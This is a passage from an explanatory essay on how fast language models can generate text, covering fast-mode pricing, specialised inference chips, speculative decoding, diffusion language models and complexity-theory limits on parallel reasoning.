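Higher costs may explain part of the difference. The k² rule ignores fixed delays, and real systems often generate each user's tokens faster by using smaller batches. In the textbook example from the previous section, reducing the batch from 64 requests to eight triples each user's speed but takes 2.6 times as much chip time per token. That is a worse trade than the k² rule implies, though still much better than paying six times the price for 2.5 times the speed.

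The cost of speed rises most steeply near the limit. For Llama 70B with a short context, LIMINAL finds that cutting each user's speed by 7 per cent, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, allows nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. In Sankaralingam's figures for Llama 405B, 128 GPUs can give one user 780 tokens per second, or produce 16,000 in total for many users at 42 each. The single user gets 19 times the speed but uses about 20 times as much hardware per token.

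Price also depends on what customers will pay. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) see the popularity of premium fast modes as proof that users value speed, and suggest that these modes may earn higher profit margins than ordinary service. Anthropic doesn't publish its costs, so we can't tell from the sixfold price how much of the premium was profit.

Anthropic has since extended fast mode to newer models, still at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. In May 2026, it priced fast mode for Opus 4.8 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The last column of the table gives the cost of generating a 20,000-token answer.

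| Model in fast mode | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 20,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $16 | $80 | $1.60 |
| Opus 5.5 | $8 | $40 | $0.80 |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |

Fast output from Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less than fast output from the two older Opus models. The price also reflects what each model costs to run at normal speed, so the difference doesn't prove that speed itself has become cheaper.

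The first time a user turns on fast mode in a conversation, Anthropic charges the full input price for everything in the context, because fast and standard modes keep separate caches. In a long conversation with 500,000 tokens of context, this costs $4 on Opus 5.5 before any output charges. Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks.

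Customers can't always get the extra speed, even if they are willing to pay for it. Those who exceed Anthropic's separate limit for fast requests go back to standard speed until a waiting period ends. OpenAI offers Ultrafast only to selected customers and plans to admit more as capacity grows. OpenAI gave no price in its preview, so it isn't yet clear how much customers would pay for a 14-fold speed-up of a frontier model.

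Fast generation can even be cheap if the buyer accepts a chip designed for a single model. Kaitchup puts the price of the Taalas chip's output at about $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with $0.10 for the same model from Cerebras, which is also eight times slower. A single-model chip can leave out the memory for the weights and much of the arithmetic capacity that sits idle when a GPU runs small batches, but the saving lasts only as long as customers want that model.

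### Could a program take ten milliseconds?

Gwern expects much larger gains than any of these products offer. In one demonstration, Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. He would not be surprised if a combination of improvements cut this to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speed-up.

Four of the ten routes he lists keep the same model. Engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, specialise them further, build the weights into the circuit, or compute with light instead of electricity. Other routes keep the weights but change the procedure, such as by running several short chains of thought at once and picking the best.

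Gwern's other suggestions change the task or replace the model. He suggests a very terse programming language designed for language models, and compressing chains of thought into a few passes. He also suggests shrinking the model by storing its weights in fewer bits, removing some weights, and training smaller networks to imitate it. At one point he imagines halving a model a dozen times, which would reduce 70 billion weights to about 17 million.

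If the task in the demonstration consisted entirely of generation, the model wrote about 2,250 tokens. Writing all of them in 10 milliseconds would take 225,000 tokens per second, which would leave an 80-layer model 56 nanoseconds for each layer. The Taalas chip, the fastest hardware described so far, reaches a thirteenth of that speed with a model about a ninth of the size. At the 12,000 tokens per second that Taalas simulated for DeepSeek R1, a model could write 120 tokens in 10 milliseconds. That would be eight times as fast as in the demonstration, and the remaining factor of almost 19 would have to come from writing fewer tokens or producing many of them at once.

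Gwern's estimate is therefore mostly about a different model that would do the same job. He doesn't estimate the gain from each route separately, and some of the gains overlap. Shorter programs, for example, leave less for parallel prediction to speed up. The replacement would also have to write equally good programs, and even mild compression can reduce quality. When Cerebras launched its service in 2024, it reported that models with 16-bit weights scored up to 5 per cent higher than 8-bit versions, though it was selling the 16-bit versions and so had a commercial reason to stress this. A dozen halvings would be far more drastic. Gwern doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within 10 milliseconds. He uses the example to argue that an AI no more intelligent than a person could still be vastly faster.

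### Have frontier models become faster?

Models of a fixed size have become much faster on specialised chips. When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, Willison reported 450 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B and 1,800 for Llama 3.1 8B. By 2025 Gwern was citing 1,500 for a 70B Llama model, and in early 2026 Taalas claimed 17,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary GPUs improved less. In Erdil's detailed model, two generations of NVIDIA chips raise the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B by less than 50%.

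The table compares these speeds with those of frontier models. Er says that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Fable 5 and five times as fast as Opus 4.8's fast mode, which implies speeds of about 68 and 150 tokens per second. The comparisons are rough because the figures come from different tests and some come from the sellers.

| Model and service | Period | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Cerebras | August 2024 | 450 |
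| Llama 70B, Cerebras | 2025 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Cerebras | August 2024 | 1,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | February 2026 | 17,000 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, standard | 2025 | about 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | August 2026 | about 54 |
| Fable 5, standard | mid-2026 | about 68 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | mid-2026 | about 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 |

The standard speed of OpenAI's flagship models hardly changed between 2025 and August 2026, and may have fallen slightly. Larger models could explain this. Under Erdil's square-root rule, quadrupling a model's weights cancels out a doubling of speed. But providers may equally have used better hardware to serve larger batches at lower cost, and most standard services were not running on the specialised chips with the largest gains. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their model sizes or batch sizes, so these figures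 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The fastest speed offered for a frontier model rose sharply. In July 2026, mtslive reported the fast mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, at about 100 tokens per second. A month later, Ultrafast offered up to 750 tokens per second, but only to customers in OpenAI's preview.

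## Can a model produce several tokens in one pass?

Generation speeds up if each forward pass takes less time or yields more than one token. Speculative decoding guesses several tokens with little compute, then uses the large model to check them all in one pass, without any loss of quality. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at the same time instead of generating from left to right, usually with some loss of quality.

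### How speculative decoding works

Although a language model writes its tokens one at a time, it can check several existing ones in a single pass, just as it processes a prompt. Since reading the weights takes up most of the pass, checking five tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. The method repeats four steps:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, one after another.
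2. The large model processes all of them in one pass. For each position, this gives the probability that the large model assigns to every possible token.
3. The system goes through the draft from left to right and accepts or rejects each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. At the first rejection, the system picks a replacement and discards the rest of the draft, which continued from the wrong token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token, because the large model's pass has already produced the probabilities for the next position.

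Each pass therefore yields at least one token, and at most one more than the draft contained.

### Why the output stays the same

Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x, and p(x) the large model's. The system accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so it chooses only among tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did.

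Suppose a weather forecast can continue with "rain", "snow" or "fog":

| Token | Draft model | Large model | Drafted and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| snow | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| fog | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The draft model proposes "rain" too often, so the system accepts it only five times in seven. It always accepts "snow" and "fog". The system rejects "rain" in 20 per cent of all cases and replaces it equally often with "snow" and "fog", because the draft model proposes each of them 10 points too rarely. The final probabilities match the large model's exactly.

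The same argument works for any two distributions. The chance that the system drafts and accepts x is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). This falls short of p(x) by p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Because p adds up to 1, the shortfalls for all tokens add up to the chance of a rejection. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to the shortfalls. This fills each shortfall exactly, so x appears with probability p(x). Because this holds at every position, given the text before it, the whole text has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, even with a poor draft model that wastes time.

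### How many tokens does a pass yield?

Let γ be the number of drafted tokens and α the acceptance rate, meaning the chance that the system accepts a drafted token once it has accepted those before it. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is:

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

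In the weather example, α is 0.8. With four drafted tokens, the formula gives (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2 = 3.36 tokens per pass.

The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time. If drafting each token takes a tenth as long as a large-model pass, a four-token draft adds the time of 0.4 passes, and the speed-up falls from 3.36 to 3.36 / 1.4 = 2.4. The table shows the speed-up for other acceptance rates and a longer draft, with the same drafting time per token.

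| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass, 4 drafted | Tokens per pass, 16 drafted | Speed-up, 4 drafted | Speed-up, 16 drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4× | 0.8× |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 2.4× | 1.9× |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 2.9× | 3.2× |

The number of tokens per pass can't exceed 1 / (1 − α), where α is the acceptance rate, no matter how long the draft is. This limit is 2 at an acceptance rate of 0.5 and 5 at 0.8. When text is hard to predict, a longer draft mostly adds tokens that the system throws away, and at an acceptance rate of 0.5, a 16-token draft makes generation slower than using no draft.

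Acceptance rates are high when the next token is obvious, such as a closing bracket or a name repeated from the question. They fall when the token depends on something the large model has learned and the small one hasn't, so the speed-up varies by task. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports tests on Vicuna-33B, an older open model, in which a method that drafts by copying from the prompt ran 1.98 times as fast as ordinary decoding on one kind of task but only 1.06 times as fast on another.

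Checking a draft also slows the pass once the arithmetic units are fully busy, which happens on an H100 at about 300 tokens per pass. A draft of four tokens puts five tokens per user into each pass, so 60 users reach that limit. In a mixture of experts, the five tokens also use different experts, so each pass has to read more of them. In the earlier example, where each token uses one expert in 16, a pass with five tokens reads on average 28 per cent of the experts instead of 6 per cent.

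### From the first papers to current methods

*A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to blockwise parallel decoding, which used a stricter rule, accepting a guess only if it matched the large model's most likely token. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) then used a separate draft model for systems that turn one text into another, such as machine translators.

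The accept-and-resample rule extended the method to models that choose their tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that T5-XXL, a Google language model, ran two to three times as fast with identical outputs. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model in Steinhardt's estimate. Both results are close to the 2.4 in the example above.

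Later methods mostly improve the draft. In multi-token prediction, developers train extra outputs on the large model so that each pass predicts several tokens ahead and the next pass checks them, which removes the need for a separate draft model. In the tests on Vicuna-33B, Medusa, a method of this type, gave speed-ups of 1.85x on one kind of task and 2.22x on another. EAGLE, which uses a small drafter trained on the large model's internal state, reached 2.14x and 2.81x.

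Google has since built multi-token prediction into its Gemma 4 models. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, the versions with 12 to 31 billion weights generate 190 to 440 tokens per second on one H100. The comparison doesn't include the same models without multi-token prediction, so it doesn't show how much the method contributes to these speeds.

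An ordinary draft model writes one token at a time, so long drafts take a long time to produce. DFlash, a method from 2026, drafts a whole block in a single pass. If each draft pass took a tenth as long as one of the large model's and the acceptance rate stayed at 0.8, drafting 16 tokens in a single pass would give a speed-up of 4.4, compared with 1.9 for drafting them one at a time.

On eight Blackwell GPUs running GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash slightly more than doubles the speed for a single user with no one else on the machine, which is the gain that matters for one long chain of thought. NVIDIA's advertised "up to 15x" is the gain in total throughput when every user must get 500 to 600 tokens per second. Ordinary decoding is close to its speed limit at that rate and can serve very few users at once. DFlash also produced 1.5 times the throughput of EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, at the same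 speed per user.

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) reports a speedup of up to three times with Uno, a model that has a small set of extra weights for generating several tokens at once. Its output has the same distribution as the underlying model's. Uno was still faster at the largest batch that fit on the device, where little computing capacity should be idle. If other groups confirm this, the method would help busy providers as well as single users.

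The papers test different models on different chips, so their figures don't form a proper trend. Even so, the speedup for one user was two to three times in 2022, and the best of these 2026 results are in the same range.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models became popular as image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many rounds. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) begins with the simplest equivalent for text, masked diffusion. The model starts with a row of blanks. In each round, it estimates token probabilities for every blank at once, fills in some of them, and uses the result as input for the next round. If it fills in 256 blanks over 32 rounds, it averages eight tokens per pass.

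Google's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens instead of blanks and improves the whole block over several passes. It writes long texts block by block. Each pass works on hundreds of positions, so it uses arithmetic units that sit idle when an ordinary model serves a single user.

A model that fills in several tokens in the same round can't choose each one based on the others. Suppose a sentence needs the name of a city, and the model correctly assigns equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles". The first word is equally likely to be "New" or "Los", and the second "York" or "Angeles". If the model picks the two words independently, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, so half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Better training can't fix this, since the probabilities for each position are already correct. An ordinary model avoids the error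 by choosing the first word, then estimating the probabilities for the second given that choice.

Taking the most likely word at each position doesn't solve the problem either. If the probabilities are 30 per cent for Los Angeles, 25 for New York and 20 for New Orleans, with the rest spread over cities with other names, the model would produce "New Angeles", because "New" is the most likely first word, at 45 per cent, and "Angeles" is the most likely second word, at 30.

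### How much quality does parallel filling cost?

The loss depends on how much knowing some tokens helps predict the others, which information theory measures as mutual information. In the example with two equally likely cities, knowing either word determines the other, so each carries one bit of information about the other. The results of separate coin tosses carry no information about one another, so a model could fill in any number of them in one round without error. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves an upper limit on the sampling error that is proportional to the total mutual information divided by the number of rounds. A longer text usually has more total mutual information, so it needs more rounds to keep the same limit.

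*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng et al., 2025) shows that the answer depends on what counts as an error. In simple languages where each token depends on a fixed number of tokens before it, a small number of rounds is enough to produce fluent text with few errors per token, however long the text is.

If the whole sequence has to be correct, a diffusion model may need a number of rounds proportional to the sequence's length. The proof uses an artificial language in which text consists of short intervals and the tokens within each interval must fit together. If the model fills in two positions of the same interval in one round, they clash with a probability of at least a quarter, even when the model has learned the language almost perfectly. The positions for each round are random, so with N rounds, two given positions have about a 1 in N chance of being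 filled in together. A text with twice as many intervals has twice as many chances of a clash, so the model needs twice as many rounds to compensate. It could still use, for example, a quarter as many rounds as there are tokens, but the proportional saving wouldn't grow with the length of the text.

The same output can score very differently under the two standards. If one token in a hundred is wrong and the errors are independent, an essay will still read well, but a 200-token program will be free of errors only 13 per cent of the time. How diffusion models perform on inherently serial problems is a separate theoretical question.

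*ParallelBench* (2025) tested for this loss with realistic tasks that are trivial for people and ordinary language models. Diffusion models that filled in many positions at once sometimes produced much worse output. Suppose the task is to put five names in random order. Every name is equally likely in every position, so a model that fills in all five positions in one round uses each name exactly once only 5!/5⁵ of the time, or about 4 per cent. A model that writes one name at a time can avoid repeats because each choice takes the earlier names into account.

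In principle, a diffusion model could fill in many positions per pass when they are nearly independent and few when they are not. *ParallelBench* found in 2025 that current methods adjust poorly to the difficulty of the task, so they achieved no meaningful speed-up without losing quality. The benchmark may be harsher than ordinary use because its tasks were chosen to expose this weakness.

### The speed and quality of current models

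Diffusion models were already fast in 2025. *Mercury* (2025) reported 1,109 and 737 tokens per second on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for two coding models from the company Inception, and *Seed Diffusion* reported 2,146 on NVIDIA H20s. Both claimed competitive quality on coding tests.

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because it is based on an ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 4 26B. In Google's tests, it generated 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for the ordinary model, but scored lower on every quality test, including mathematics, coding and science questions. Its speed advantage is smaller over the Gemma 4 models with multi-token prediction. Averaged over two tests, DiffusionGemma scored about 71 per cent at 1,100 tokens per second, while those models scored 75 to 83 per cent at up to 440 tokens per second.

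O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026, *DiffusionGemma*) call the model experimental and claim up to four times the usual speed on dedicated GPUs. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* reports over 1,100 tokens per second for small batches. The advantage should shrink on a busy server, because large batches already occupy the arithmetic units and the model processes every position in a block several times. Willison (2026, *DiffusionGemma*) tried the model on NVIDIA's public service and got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second including all delays.

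Artificial Analysis has independently scored several fast commercial models on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Celeris*, *Inception* and *Gemma 4 26B A4B (Reasoning)*. Gemma 4 writes its tokens in order, and its score is an estimate.

| Model | Index score | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, with reasoning | 17 | 95 |
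| Mercury 2.5 | 12 | 728 |
| Mercury 2 | 11 | 455 |
| Celeris-1 | 6 | 1,521 |

The order by score is almost the reverse of the order by speed. Gemma 4 is a small open model, so the fast models lose more than the last few points of frontier performance. They are much cheaper, though, at $0.70 per million output tokens for Celeris-1 and a list price of $0.75 for Mercury 2.5, compared with $40 for the fast mode of Opus 5.5.

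Inception's own claims are more favourable. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Ermon gives a speed of 1,107 tokens per second and a 40 per cent increase in intelligence over Mercury 2. On the index, the score rose from 11 to 12, or 9 per cent. In slightly earlier figures from Artificial Analysis, Mercury 2 scored higher than Mercury 2.5, by 14 to 12.

Reports from August 2026 put Celeris-1 at 2,158 tokens per second, with an index score of 12. Its later score of 6 can't be compared directly with the 12, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime. The 12 probably comes from version 4.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published results in June, or from version 4.1.1, launched on 6 August. The best models scored about 60 at that time. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, with its longest reasoning. If the August figures are right, Celeris-1 was almost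 three times as fast as OpenAI's Ultrafast service for Sol but had a fifth of Sol's score.

The speed of Celeris-1 also depends on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis measured the 1,521 tokens per second with prompts of 10,000 tokens, excluding the wait for the first token. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1* later listed 720, after Artificial Analysis began dividing the output by the total time of a request. The wait takes up most of the time for a short answer. Celeris-1 takes 0.89 seconds to deliver 500 tokens, including 0.56 seconds before the first token arrives.

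### Which tokens have to wait?

At 3.36 tokens per pass, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens takes about 6,000 passes of the large model instead of 20,000. The other 14,000 tokens did not need separate passes, because a method that uses less compute had already found acceptable tokens. The tokens may still depend on one another. An ordinary draft model also generates tokens in order, but each step takes less time.

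A model can't reliably choose several tokens independently when later tokens have to match an earlier choice that it hasn't made yet. If it could write either "New York" or "Los Angeles" and picks each word independently, it will sometimes write "New Angeles". It can avoid this by choosing both words together or treating them as a single unit, or it can correct the mismatch in a later round. Reasoning probably contains many choices like this, such as which method to try on a problem, along with many tokens that merely complete a phrase or repeat an equation.

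The lossless methods therefore make generation two or three times faster. Even on chips like those Taalas simulated, generation would have to be almost 19 times faster for Gwern's ten-millisecond program. Such chips have less idle arithmetic capacity for the methods to exploit, but even if they gained a threefold speedup, the model would still have to do the job in about a sixth as many tokens.

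## Are some problems sequential on any hardware?

A model can only produce several tokens in one pass if some of them don't depend on the others. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and processors they require, gives reasons to think that very little of the work in some problems can be done in parallel. If so, no chip or decoding method can avoid a long chain of steps on those problems.

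### Depth and width

Complexity theorists often describe a computation as a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and its width is the number of gates at one level. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so the depth is the time a perfectly parallel machine would need.

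Suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,024 times, and the problem is to work out where each cup ends up. This looks sequential because the obvious method is to follow the cups through one rearrangement after another. But two successive rearrangements can be merged into one without knowing where the cups were beforehand. With enough processors, the first can be merged with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. That leaves 512 rearrangements, and after ten rounds of merging only one is left.

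Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit from its wiring diagram and its inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, and nobody has found a way to summarise a long stretch of an arbitrary circuit before its inputs are known.

### From TC0 to P

The classes below make this difference exact. The length of the input is n, and "polynomial" means at most n^k for some fixed k.

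| Class | Size of the circuits | Depth of the circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Polynomial | Constant, however large n is | Is the number of 1s in a string odd? |
| TC1 | Polynomial | Proportional to log n | Where do the cups end up? |
| TC | Polynomial | A fixed power of log n | Everything in TC0, TC1, TC2 and so on |
| P | Polynomial | No separate limit | What does this circuit output? |

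All four classes allow AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. A simple program must also be able to write out the circuit for each n. Otherwise, someone could do the hard computation in advance and build the results into the circuit. P is more commonly defined, equivalently, as the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A problem in P is P-complete if a program with very little memory can translate every other problem in P into it. The circuit value problem is the standard example. These translations are easy to run in parallel, so if a single P-complete problem were in TC, all of P would be. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that P is larger than TC, which would put every P-complete problem outside TC.

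### What a model can do in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC0 in a single pass, as long as its numbers have no more than about log n digits for a prompt of n tokens. Each layer multiplies numbers and adds them up over all positions, which a circuit of constant depth can do at that precision. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, so the whole circuit also has constant depth, and a longer prompt only makes it wider.

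If P is larger than TC0, no transformer can exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes from the parallel design that makes transformers so efficient to train, and that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. They point out that the result applies to exact solutions for large enough inputs, so a given model may still handle small cases.

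In principle, a wide enough model could make up for missing depth by memorising answers, but the width required would be impractical. Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a table covering every sequence of ten rearrangements would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit is even tighter for models that round every intermediate number to a fixed number of bits. One pass of such a model can only solve problems in AC0, the smaller class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without majority gates. For long enough strings, the model can't tell in one pass whether the number of 1s is odd.

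### Why a chain of thought helps

A model that writes intermediate results can go beyond these limits. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a chain of T tokens can evaluate any circuit of T gates. The model spends one token on each gate:

1. It uses attention to find the values of the gate's two inputs, either in the prompt or among the tokens it has already written.
2. Its feed-forward block computes the gate's output.
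3. It writes the output as the next token, which later passes can read directly.

The third step matters most because a value that took a thousand gates to compute is now a token, so the next pass can use its full depth to continue from there. Li and colleagues think this also explains why, in an earlier experiment, models that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than when they answered immediately. The dots gave the models extra passes but didn't carry results from one pass to the next.

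The gain depends on the length of the chain. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that about log n tokens add very little, while about n tokens are enough to simulate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, which covers the cup problem. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, although Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model that many times would probably be intractable in practice. According to a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a chain of unlimited length lets a transformer simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

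These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem in its mathematical form. Models that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among five options, whereas models with a chain of thought solved the task. Other models learned to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't read them back as input, and they failed too. The chain therefore helped by adding sequential computation rather than by giving the models more to learn from.

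The cup problem also shows that a task a model can't solve in a single pass doesn't necessarily need a long chain. Tracking 1,024 rearrangements in order takes 1,024 steps, but merging them in parallel takes ten. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, call this the sequentiality bottleneck. In their example, an arithmetic expression takes eleven steps in a chain, but three if a model evaluates independent parts at the same time.

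### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues therefore use a stricter test in their paper on the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, so that no circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that is a fixed power of log n. The cup problem fails this test. Their hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks requires more serial computation, and that parallel computation can't replace it. They conjecture that four kinds of problem are inherently serial, with evidence of varying strength:

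| Problem | Evidence, assuming that P is larger than TC |
|---|---|
| Predicting a cellular automaton | Proofs for particular automata |
| Predicting the motion of many bodies | Proofs that idealised bodies can simulate any computer |
| Choosing good actions in a sequence of decisions | A proof for a specially constructed environment |
| Answering mathematical questions | Resemblance to a P-complete problem |

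A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states. One called Rule 110 has only a single row of cells and eight simple update rules, but it can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for every computation. Similarly, in mechanics, perfectly elastic billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can reproduce any computer, so predicting their positions is as hard as running an arbitrary program.

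Liu and colleagues prove a new theorem about decisions. An agent sees two circuits with their inputs already set. One is arbitrary, and the other is a chain of gates that all output 1. The agent picks a gate from one circuit, which removes the other, and may then pick one more gate per turn. If all the gates it has picked output 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it gets nothing. To choose well on the first turn, the agent has to estimate the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in the arbitrary circuit. An older result shows that computing even a rough estimate, within any constant factor, is P-complete. Any parallel decision rule will therefore do arbitrarily badly in some versions of this environment. The theorem does not show that ordinary decisions resemble these cases.

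The case for inherently sequential problems is weakest in mathematics. Liu and colleagues note that a grade-school word problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, much like a circuit that does arithmetic. But this resemblance doesn't prove that word problems are inherently sequential, and a typical one has only a handful of quantities. If each intermediate result is used only once, the graph is a tree whose branches can be worked out in parallel, as in Svete and Sabharwal's expression. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which one long chain beat a vote among several short ones.

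### Does the theorem on diffusion cover text?

A diffusion model runs its network many times, so it might seem to gain serial computation from each round, just as a chain of thought does. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. If one pass of the network stays within TC0 and the model can solve a problem reliably, even with infinitely many rounds, then the problem itself is in TC0. (Strictly, this is a looser version of TC0, in which no program has to be able to write out the circuits.)

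The proof relies on how quickly diffusion converges. After T rounds, the distance between the model's output and the correct distribution is at most

c · (d · (log T)³ / T + ε · √(log T))

where c is a constant, d is the dimension of the set of possible answers, and ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove noise. If d stays fixed as the problem grows and ε is small enough, a fixed number of rounds is sufficient for inputs of any length. A fixed number of passes, each of constant depth, still has constant depth. Further rounds only polish an answer that the model has essentially already reached.

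The theorem doesn't directly cover the text models in the previous section. It assumes the model removes continuous random noise, but those models start with blanks or random tokens and replace whole tokens. It also requires d to stay fixed, while a model that writes out its reasoning has more text to fill in on harder problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this second limit, though they see little evidence so far that diffusion models for text gain much from serial computation.

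An earlier paper, *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025), studies a setting closer to text, in which each token is assigned a region of a continuous space. It shows that a network that removes noise perfectly stays within TC0, while one that doesn't have to remove noise correctly can simulate any Turing machine. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that continuous diffusion models for text can reach TC1. Unless TC0 and TC1 are the same, this is possible only if such models don't meet one of the theorem's conditions.

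Svete and Sabharwal analyse masked diffusion, which does operate on whole tokens. They find a similar limit for a model that fills in blanks in random order and predicts every blank perfectly. Such a model might have to fill in the final answer first, so it must be able to predict the answer in one pass. If the model can choose which blanks to fill in, it can leave the answer until last and solve anything that a chain of thought can, with some overhead. But if the number of rounds is a fixed power of log n and the number of tokens is polynomial in n, it can solve only problems in TC. An inherently serial problem would take many more rounds, and the model would lose much of its speed advantage.

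Liu describes a Sudoku experiment that is consistent with this. A diffusion model that filled in all the digits at once solved easy puzzles but failed on hard ones, and it did best when it filled in one digit at a time. However, complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they don't strictly apply to an ordinary Sudoku, which has a fixed size.

### How much follows in practice?

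The argument depends on the belief that P is larger than TC. Liu and colleagues accept that their distinction between parallel and serial problems would no longer hold if someone proved the two equal. That seems unlikely, since every problem in P would then have a highly parallel solution, including the many P-complete problems for which nobody has found one.

In practice, other limits matter more than whether a problem is in TC. A problem outside TC can still be solved in far fewer sequential steps. A parallel method that reduced the number of steps to its square root would cut a million steps to a thousand, but the problem could remain outside TC because square roots grow faster than any power of a logarithm. But a problem in TC may need too many processors to be worth running in parallel. A polynomial limit allows n³ gates, which is 10¹⁸ for an input of a million bits.

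The theory also concerns the hardest cases and exact answers, so everyday cases may still allow a shortcut or a good approximation. For example, nobody has to follow each molecule to predict the pressure of a gas. But approximation doesn't always help. Besides the depth estimate in its theorem, the paper mentions linear programming, a common way to plan production or transport, as a problem that is P-complete even to approximate.

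The theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, not how long each step takes, so faster hardware shortens the wait without changing the problem's class. Liu and colleagues name Cerebras's wafer-scale chip as an example of the low-latency processors they call for.

### Handing the steps to a program

If a problem needs a million dependent steps and a model writes one token for each, the model takes 2.8 hours at 100 tokens per second and 22 minutes at 750. One token per step is optimistic. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. At that rate, a million steps would take 5.4 days at 100 tokens per second and 17 hours at 750.

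Those times also assume that the model doesn't slow down as its context fills. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) notes that diffusion models have to keep every intermediate result as tokens, so the memory they need grows with the length of the computation. It adds that ordinary language models have a similar limit. For Llama 3 70B, the key-value cache for a million tokens would take about 330 GB, more than twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights.

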